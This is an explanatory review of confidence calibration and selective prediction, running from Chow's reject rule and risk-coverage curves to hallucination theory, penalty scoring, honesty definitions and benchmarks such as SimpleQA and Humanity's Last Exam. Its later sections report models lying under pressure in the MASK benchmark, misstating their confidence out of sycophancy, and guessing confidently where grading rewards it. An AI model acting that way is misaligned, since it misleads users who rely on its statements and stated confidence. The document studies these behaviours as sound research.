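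Both results require p to be the real chance of a right answer. If an overconfident network gives 0.95 to a group of characters that it reads correctly only 80% of the time, then with the costs above, Chow's rule answers them at an average cost of 2, when rejecting them would cost 1. In practice a designer has only estimated probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can help if a classifier is overconfident on one class and underconfident on another.

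Calibration makes the threshold correct on average, but it doesn't make the option to decline useful. A calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 declines every question at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.7.

### Risk and coverage

People often can't quantify the harm of an error, but they can still compare the trade-offs a classifier offers between coverage and selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is usually its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. If the confidence signal is useful, the risk falls as the classifier answers fewer cases.

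Suppose a network handles 300 cases. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 95 right, gives another 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 80 right, and gives the last 100 a confidence of 0.97 and gets 60 right. The table shows the total penalty if each error adds 10 and each rejection adds 1.

| Cases the network answers | Coverage | Error rate on those cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
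| None | 0% | – | 300 |
| Confidence of 0.99 | 33% | 5% | 250 |
| Confidence of 0.98 or more | 67% | 12.5% | 350 |
| All | 100% | 21.7% | 650 |

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied selective classification to deep networks. A selective classifier has two functions, f, which makes the prediction, and g, which determines whether to give it. The developer starts with a trained network, a labelled sample and a target error rate, such as 2%. The method then looks for a g that lets the classifier answer as many cases as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding the target error rate below a small number δ.

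The δ is necessary because a threshold can look good on a small sample by luck. If a network answers 149 held-out cases above some threshold without an error, the developer can be 95% sure that its true error rate there is below 2%. Twenty error-free cases would be much weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the threshold in advance, and choosing the best of many thresholds requires a stricter test.

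A developer can also set the coverage and minimise the risk, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes. A hospital might do this if its radiologists have time to read only a fifth of the scans. Either way, the developer needs a confidence score and a threshold for it.

### Ranking cases and pricing them

The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting a network's errors and inputs unlike its training data. They found that the probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence" but still tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the baseline worked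 for images, text and speech, and was still hard to beat five years later.

The confidences of the network in the table are also far too high, but they put the cases in the right order, which is enough to choose which cases to answer at a given level of coverage. To answer a third of the cases, the network should take those with a confidence of 0.99. It would take the same ones if their confidence were 0.6 and the others' were lower. Any change to the confidences that keeps their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

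Setting a threshold from costs requires confidences that are accurate probabilities. If an error costs 10 and a rejection costs 1, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9. The network's confidence is above 0.9 in all 300 cases, so it answers every one, at a total cost of 650. Rejecting them all would cost 300. A developer with labelled cases could find the best threshold, which lies between 0.98 and 0.99, by measuring how often the network is right at each confidence, but this amounts to calibrating the network.

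### Questions from another source

Miscalibration can also make confidence rank cases in the wrong order if it is worse for some inputs than for others. Suppose a question-answering system gets 500 familiar questions, which it answers with 0.85 confidence and 85% accuracy, and 500 unfamiliar ones, which it answers with 0.90 confidence and 50% accuracy. The system ranks the unfamiliar questions first, so no confidence threshold can reach 80% accuracy. A system that ranked the familiar questions first could answer only those and be right on 85% of them.

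In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) took a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the questions from other sources, so declining to answer whenever its softmax probability was low worked poorly.

The researchers trained a separate model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the question-answering model will be wrong, and the system declines to answer when an error is likely. They trained the calibrator partly on the model's behavior on questions from outside SQuAD, which helped even when those questions came from a different source than the test questions. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of the questions with the calibrator and 48% with the model's own probabilities. For every 1,000 questions, that is 64 more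 right answers and 16 more wrong ones.

The gain is useful but modest, since the system still left 44% of the questions unanswered. More importantly, the calibrator did not need examples from the test source, whereas Desai and Durrett's temperatures would have needed labelled examples of the unfamiliar data to work well on it. Anthropic's P(IK) predictor also did better on new tasks after more varied training.

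### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, a later paper in El-Yaniv and Wiener's line of work, a classifier that declines a case outputs "I don't know". A language model can write those words without any added mechanism, but it often writes a wrong answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

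Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods. Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace them first to pretraining. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a base model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will spread its probability over 365 dates, and the date it writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Each probability of 1/365 is accurate, so the error comes from writing a date at all.

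Their theorem makes this general. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random falsehoods. Let |V| be the number of plausible statements that are valid and |E| the number that are false, and sort a statement as valid if the base model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

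In this formula δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model's own text and the training text get a probability above 1/|E| from the model. Training with log loss pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. So a model with low δ makes frequent errors if it can't tell true statements from false ones and there are many more false ones.

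For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the theorem extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

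Calibration, in the special sense used in this argument, requires only that the model's own text exceed the cut-off about as often as the training text does. A model that always writes "I don't know" fails this badly, because all of its text is above the cut-off and the only training text above it is "I don't know" itself. Yet a model can decline every question it can't answer and still give confidences for the rest that are calibrated in the ordinary sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an assistant has to choose between honest confidence and avoiding falsehoods. It does imply that developers should want some loss of calibration, in the special sense, after post-training.

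### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has had limited success because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

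"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, taken from two widely used leaderboards and two separate tests. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades chat responses from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions seem to give an unhelpful "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer that contains hallucinations a 5 or 6.

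OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks and extends it to training. If the reward model in RLHF scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training pushes the language model towards detailed fabrication.

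The proof shows that the grading rewards guessing. How much this explains about actual models depends on how strongly developers optimise for these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues do not measure this in their 2025 paper, but infer it from the benchmarks' prominence in leaderboards and company reports. They also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem, noting that a model with web search still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

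### Penalties for wrong answers

Their proposal is to tell the model, in each question's instructions, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess at 0.7 confidence then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At 0.8 confidence the expected score is +0.2. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

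This is Chow's rule with the losses measured in points. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point, so c₀ = 1. A wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) points, so c = 1/(1 − t). Chow's threshold is therefore 1 − c₀/c = 1 − (1 − t) = t.

On SimpleQA, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order of the two OpenAI models, putting GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | o4-mini, per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
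|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

Both models score below zero at a penalty of 1, so each would have done better by declining every question. However, these scores are only recalculated from the published results, and a model told about the penalty might have answered fewer questions.

Some Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did, and researchers have added such penalties to specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want two changes. First, they want the instructions to state the penalty, because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. A model tuned to answer when it is at least 60% confident does well if the hidden penalty is 1 and badly if it is 9, whereas a model given the penalty can adjust to it. Second, they want the main benchmarks to include penalties, since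 a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh many popular ones that reward guessing.

A model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration if it declines correctly at every threshold t. The model never has to state a probability, because a tester can check its accuracy at different thresholds instead. For instance, it should get right between 75% and 90% of the questions that it answers at t = 0.75 but declines at t = 0.9. The researchers consider this more useful than the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam reports, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

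The grading scheme has limits, most of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous falsehood as equal errors, and it does not account for hedged answers or requests for clarification. It also does not suit requests such as "write a biography", where one response can contain dozens of claims. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. They reply that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if its value is arbitrary.

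### Testing the proposal in 2026

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, tried the scoring on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
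2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it declines.

When the questions stated no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. The researchers then added a scoring rule to each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For simplicity, they described the rule as partial credit for declining instead of a penalty for errors, which leads to the same decisions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, and the safeguard beat the ordinary answers for every model at every threshold. At a threshold of 0, where declining makes no sense, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers.

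Without the safeguard, the models did not adjust enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence. This is overconfidence in the sense that matters for Chow's rule, and the researchers could detect it without seeing the models' probabilities.

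The experiment supports the claim about incentives better than the claim about remedies. It shows that stated penalties would favour a known way of reducing errors on one set of short factual questions, but it doesn't test whether developers would train models differently if leaderboards used such penalties. The researchers caution that they ran the four models at default settings, so the results are not a controlled comparison between them.

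Anthropic used a version of this scoring, called "net score", in a 2026 evaluation, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), student notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT in March. The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, but not suited to every use. A guess that is right 60% of the time earns 0.2 points on average, so the net score rewards it even when a wrong answer could be dangerous, as with a question about how many people an elevator can carry.

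## How did calibration become part of AI honesty?

Chow's rule is a way to minimise the loss from wrong answers, and the early case for calibrating neural networks was just as practical. Besides the examples of self-driving cars and automated diagnosis, Guo and colleagues gave two more reasons in 2017, neither of them about honesty. People understand probabilities intuitively, so a good confidence estimate helps them decide whether to trust a network whose workings they can't interpret. Developers can also combine calibrated probabilities with other models, for example by adding a language model to a speech recogniser.

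Brier had considered honesty much earlier, when he designed his score, but his concern was human forecasters, who can believe that the chance of rain is 60% and announce 90%. An image classifier can't do this, because its softmax output is the only confidence it gives. But a language model can write "I'm certain" when its repeated answers to the same question disagree.

### Three definitions from 2021

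In late 2021, three groups published accounts of what people should expect from such models. Each group placed calibration differently.

The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discussed calibration and honesty one after the other, as two ways to help the people who monitor a model. Monitors who can't tell when to override a model may "unduly defer to models and cede too much control". Calibrated probabilities help them judge how far to trust it, and an honest model, which asserts only what it believes, gives them an accurate picture of its beliefs. The paper suggested that future models could explain what a forecast depends on, for example by giving an event a 60% chance if some other event happens and 25% if it doesn't. It also suggested testing honesty by looking for contradictions, since a model that contradicts itself can't be asserting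 only what it believes.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, were more interested in rules that an outside body could enforce. They defined three properties, for any statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

An honest system with accurate beliefs is truthful. A system that never states anything is both honest and truthful, so developers also have to make it useful.

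Evans and colleagues included calibration in a wider ideal they called broad truthfulness. Broadly truthful systems avoid misleading people even with true statements, and are "well-calibrated, self-aware, and open about the limits of their knowledge". They wanted AI systems to meet this ideal but thought it too vague to enforce, so they proposed a narrower standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

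A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still violate the narrower standard if its wording suggests much more certainty than that. On a disputed question, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, a flat assertion could count as negligent, while a tentative answer that mentions the disagreement would not. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Systems might attach a caveat to everything, and people might then ignore the caveats as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expected users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to limit caveats.

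"Truthful AI" (2021) proposed enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty because nobody has a reliable way to check what an AI system believes. Enforcing honesty would also leave a loophole, since a system whose training rewards both honesty and a false statement can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

The third account made calibration an explicit requirement of honesty. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that other researchers widely adopted. They wrote that an honest assistant should give accurate information, be calibrated, so that "it should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence", and express its uncertainty without misleading people.

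Askell and colleagues at Anthropic added that an assistant shouldn't just imitate the answers of a humble and honest expert. A model trained on human text can copy phrases such as "I may be wrong" without using them more often when it is wrong. The researchers also thought honesty was more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers might be able to train parts of it, including calibration on factual claims, without human judges.

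Their paper includes calibration curves, but only for preference models, which predict which of two texts people will prefer. All but the smallest were very well calibrated on summaries. The curves don't show whether an assistant was right 80% of the time when it claimed 80% confidence.

### An umbrella term

A group at Anthropic that included Askell went further in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which uses "honesty" as an umbrella term for "truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability, and non-deceptiveness". The paper links calibration to honesty through self-knowledge. An honest system has to report its confidence faithfully, so it must be able to recognise what it does and doesn't know. A model that gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must have some of this self-knowledge. This reasoning was part of the motivation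 for P(True) and P(IK). In the same year Owain Evans, a co-author of *Truthful AI*, worked with Lin and Hilton on training GPT-3 to state its confidence.

A model can be calibrated with very little self-knowledge by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. To show that a model knows which questions it can answer, researchers also have to measure discrimination.

### Does overstated confidence count as dishonesty?

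The argument for treating calibration as part of honesty is that people rely on a speaker's confidence. Suppose a lawyer checks any citation that an assistant is less than 90% sure of. The assistant says it is 95% sure of 100 citations, but only 60 of them are real. The lawyer checks none of them and files 40 false ones. If the assistant had said it was 60% sure, the lawyer would have checked the citations and caught the false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evaluations in which leading models invented court cases with complete confidence. They add that hedging every answer is no better, because the hedges then carry no information.

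The assistant in this example misleads the lawyer, but it isn't necessarily dishonest. That depends on how confident it was in the citations. The overconfidence in a stated number has two possible sources:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − held confidence) + (held confidence − accuracy)

The first part is a misreport of the confidence the model holds, and the second is a mistake about how often it is right. Calibration research usually measures only the total, so it can't tell these cases apart:

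| Stated confidence | Held confidence | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Reports its confidence honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 60% | No | No |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |

In the third row the two errors cancel, so the model's statements are calibrated even though they understate its internal confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same distinction. They write that stated confidence reflects both whether the model internally represents its uncertainty and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. They mention sycophancy as one reason for misreports, because a model may adjust its stated confidence to agree with the user.

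Measuring the first part of the formula requires a separate estimate of the confidence a model holds. Token probabilities, P(True) and agreement among samples could each provide one, but they often disagree, and post-training distorts some of them.

A more basic objection is that calibration depends on how many answers are wrong, not why. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 10 are wrong, it is calibrated at that level, whether the 10 are honest mistakes or deliberate lies. A model can also be honest but wrong and overconfident, for example if it learned from its training data that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president and said so with 99% confidence.

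### Honesty as admitting ignorance

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar Lincoln example to separate what a model has learned from what is true. Calibration research compares confidence with the truth rather than with what the model has learned, so the paper concludes that "a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest". Inspired by Confucius, it defines an honest model as one that gives the answer when it knows it and says it doesn't know when it doesn't. It treats calibrated confidence as a finer-grained version of this.

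"Alignment for Honesty" trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 trivia questions, after sampling ten of the model's answers to each. The simplest method counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. It trained the model to answer known questions correctly and to apologize for being unable to answer the rest. A second method added a confidence level to the answers, such as about 90% if nine of the ten samples were right. A third trained the model on all ten samples, with each wrong answer replaced by an apology.

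The score is the average of two percentages. The first is how often the retrained model declines to answer, among questions that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. The second is how often the retrained model doesn't decline, among questions the original model answered correctly. A model that never declines scores 50%, and so does one that always declines.

| Method | Honesty score | Accuracy |
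|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Answer or apology | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Training on confidence also helped with questions whose answers the model could not have known. Yang and colleagues asked models who wrote each of 1,000 papers from 2023. The model trained only to answer or apologise declined 34% of these questions, while the one trained to state its confidence as a percentage declined 87%. This is good evidence that information about confidence helps a model learn when to decline, but the researchers did not study whether the stated percentages were well calibrated.

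The honesty score has the same weakness that they identify in calibration. They couldn't observe what the model knew, so they inferred it from whether its answers were right. A sincere false belief therefore counts as ignorance. They argue that this rarely matters for ordinary trivia, where a model is more likely to have made up a wrong answer than to believe it. They also left out lying, arguing that models at the time seldom lied unless specially prompted or trained to.

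### Honesty as not lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built around such prompts. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. The paper groups calibration with research on truthfulness, which it says doesn't usually measure whether a model knowingly states something false.

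The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A prompt puts the model under pressure to state something false.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
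3. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six forms of pressure in a table. In one, the model has private facts but the prompt encourages it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics or to confirm a falsehood it has already told. If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the result doesn't count as a lie. This improves on the earlier suggestion of looking for contradictions, since a model may contradict itself simply because it is unsure.

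Ten widely used models from early 2025 or before lied in between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). A benchmark that scores only right answers would therefore have ranked many of the less honest models higher. Instructing the model to be honest helped only partly, raising the honesty score of a small Llama-2 model by about 12 points.

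The measurement is imperfect. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time. In a separate check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases. The researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test whether the models had it. They also excluded lies of omission.

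MASK measures honesty and accuracy separately. Its honesty measure compares what a model claims with what it believes, but does not check whether the model sounds as sure as it is. An assistant that presents a fact as certain when it thinks the fact is only probably true does not count as lying under MASK, although it falls short of honesty by Askell and colleagues' criterion.

### What developers report

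Developers have not always kept honesty separate from accuracy. Ren and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 for describing its honesty tests as checks on whether the model was "providing accurate and factual information". By that measure, a model can appear more honest just by knowing more.

Anthropic's researchers made calibration part of honesty in 2021, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in some reports on models, including the company's 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They want researchers to test stated confidence in its own right, with standard prompts and scoring, and to distinguish a model's knowledge from its statements. They also cite an argument that a model with accurate probabilities can still mislead people if it expresses doubt in an unnatural way, because people interpret a model's statements as they would a person's.

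## How did the test tasks change, and did they change the verdicts?

A calibration result describes a model on a particular set of questions. Over the years, researchers changed both the models and the questions, which also changed what counted as confidence and as a right answer.

| Year | Task | What counted as confidence | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Rain forecasts | Probability the forecaster stated | Rain followed |
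| 2005 | Small two-class problems | Probability of the positive class | The case was positive |
| 2017 | CIFAR-100, ImageNet and similar sets | Largest softmax probability | The prediction matched the label |
| 2019 | Distorted photographs | Largest softmax probability | The prediction matched the original photograph's label |
| 2020 | Sentence classification | Largest softmax probability | The prediction matched the label |
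| 2020 | MMLU exam questions | Probability of the answer letter | The letter matched the key |
| 2023 | TriviaQA | Stated number, or agreement among samples | The answer meant the same as a reference answer |
| 2024 | SimpleQA's short factual questions | Stated percentage, or frequency among 100 answers | A language model judged that the answer matched the reference |
| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, written by experts | Stated percentage | A language model judged that the answer matched the reference |
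| 2026 | Proofs in theoretical computer science | Probability stated while writing the proof | A program accepted the proof |

### From labels to free answers

The number of possible answers limits how overconfident a model can look. On a balanced two-class problem, a network that guesses at random with complete certainty is overconfident by 50 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the same network would be overconfident by 99 points. The 2005 problems therefore left less room for overconfidence than the image sets of 2017.

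MMLU's lettered options let researchers score a single token, but the test has become too easy. Every reasoning model in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) scored above 90%, so none could be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. Across the study's tests, ECE fell steeply as accuracy rose.

The same model can look well or poorly calibrated depending on the dataset and the prompt. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA-30B, a base model, on eight datasets. With no solved examples in the prompt, the model's ECE was 2.3% on sentence pairs and 26.1% on classifying news articles by topic. Adding one solved example cut the ECE on the news articles to 4.3% but raised it on commonsense questions from 4.8% to 23.2%. Accuracy rose on both datasets.

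When a model answers in its own words, a person or a program has to judge whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, for example, the judge may have to decide whether "Jefferson" matches "Thomas Jefferson". The judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration error. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 95 right, but the judge rejects ten of the right ones. The model then looks overconfident by 10 points, although its confidence was accurate.

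### HELM and its successors

Stanford researchers tried to make calibration a routine measurement in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). They tested 30 models and treated calibration as one of seven standard metrics, alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured it on 14 of their 16 core tasks, leaving out the two summarisation tasks, where an answer isn't simply right or wrong.

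HELM computed ECE from the models' probabilities, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. It also measured each model's accuracy on the tenth of the questions where it was most confident. The two measures often disagreed because many models could pick out the harder questions even when their probabilities were wrong. The link between accuracy and calibration also varied by task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSWAG but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

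*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a successor to HELM, dropped calibration because many newer models' services did not reveal probabilities. That ruled out the old measure, but Tian and colleagues had shown seven months earlier that researchers could instead ask assistants to state their confidence as a number. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), another successor, tested 22 models on five harder tasks using accuracy and language-model judges, and it also left out calibration. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

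### SimpleQA

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to make free-form answers easy to grade. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 questions that each have a single short answer, such as who received an engineering award in 2010. A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty.

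"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" tested calibration in two ways. The first was to ask each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but all the models overstated their confidence. The second was to ask each question 100 times and compare the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. By this measure o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was roughly calibrated, even though it had overstated its confidence on the same questions.

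The frequency result may hide some overconfidence. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, not their meaning, so two wordings of one answer count as different answers, which lowers the measured frequency. By both measures, the larger OpenAI models were better calibrated than their smaller versions. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which used the same method on Chinese questions, found the same pattern across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Every model it tested was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%.

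When SimpleQA launched, o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined most of the rest. These figures are old, but newer models also answered too many SimpleQA questions in the 2026 experiment with stated penalties.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has had a calibration column since its launch. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, most of them requiring a short exact answer. The standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answer. The calibration score is a root-mean-square (RMS) error:

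RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The worked example at the start, with a gap of 0.10 on 60% of the predictions, has an ECE of 0.06 and an RMS error of 0.077.

A model that always states 100% confidence would have an RMS error of about 100 minus its accuracy. The table compares this figure with the measured errors at launch and in February 2026. The later results come from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, and appear in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

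| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (launch) | 4.1% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (launch) | 4.6% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Pro (2026) | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |

The errors fell by 38 to 40 points for all three companies, but for different reasons. In both years, Gemini's error was 92% of what it would have been if it had always claimed to be certain, so higher accuracy can explain its whole improvement. That share fell from 91% to 72% for OpenAI's models and from 88% to 70% for Anthropic's, so their stated confidence had also become more realistic.

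Newer models are more accurate. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on this exam with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. At that accuracy, average overconfidence can't exceed about 45 points, but the scores don't measure how overconfident the models are.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

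### Questions chosen because models fail

The way the organisers chose the questions also raises the error. They gave each draft question to several leading models, and generally kept it only if the models failed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions, which then went to expert reviewers.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 draft questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, and it answers them the same way again, its accuracy is 0% and its confidence is still 80%, so it looks overconfident by 80 points although it hasn't changed. The effect is weaker in practice because a model's answers vary between attempts and other models make partly different mistakes. SimpleQA has a milder version of this problem, since its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was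 wrong.

Phan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model should notice when questions are beyond it. That is fair when a question is obviously hard, such as one about a hummingbird's tendons. But the filter also selects ordinary-looking questions that models happen to get wrong, and no model can recognise all of those. The exam is therefore a good test of whether a model stays confident on very hard material, but a poor estimate of how far to trust it on everyday questions.

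The pattern holds beyond this exam. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, even more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before seeing the data.

Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. If the key is wrong and the model is right, a justified 95% counts as a confident mistake. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They then scored the same models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs:

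| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% |

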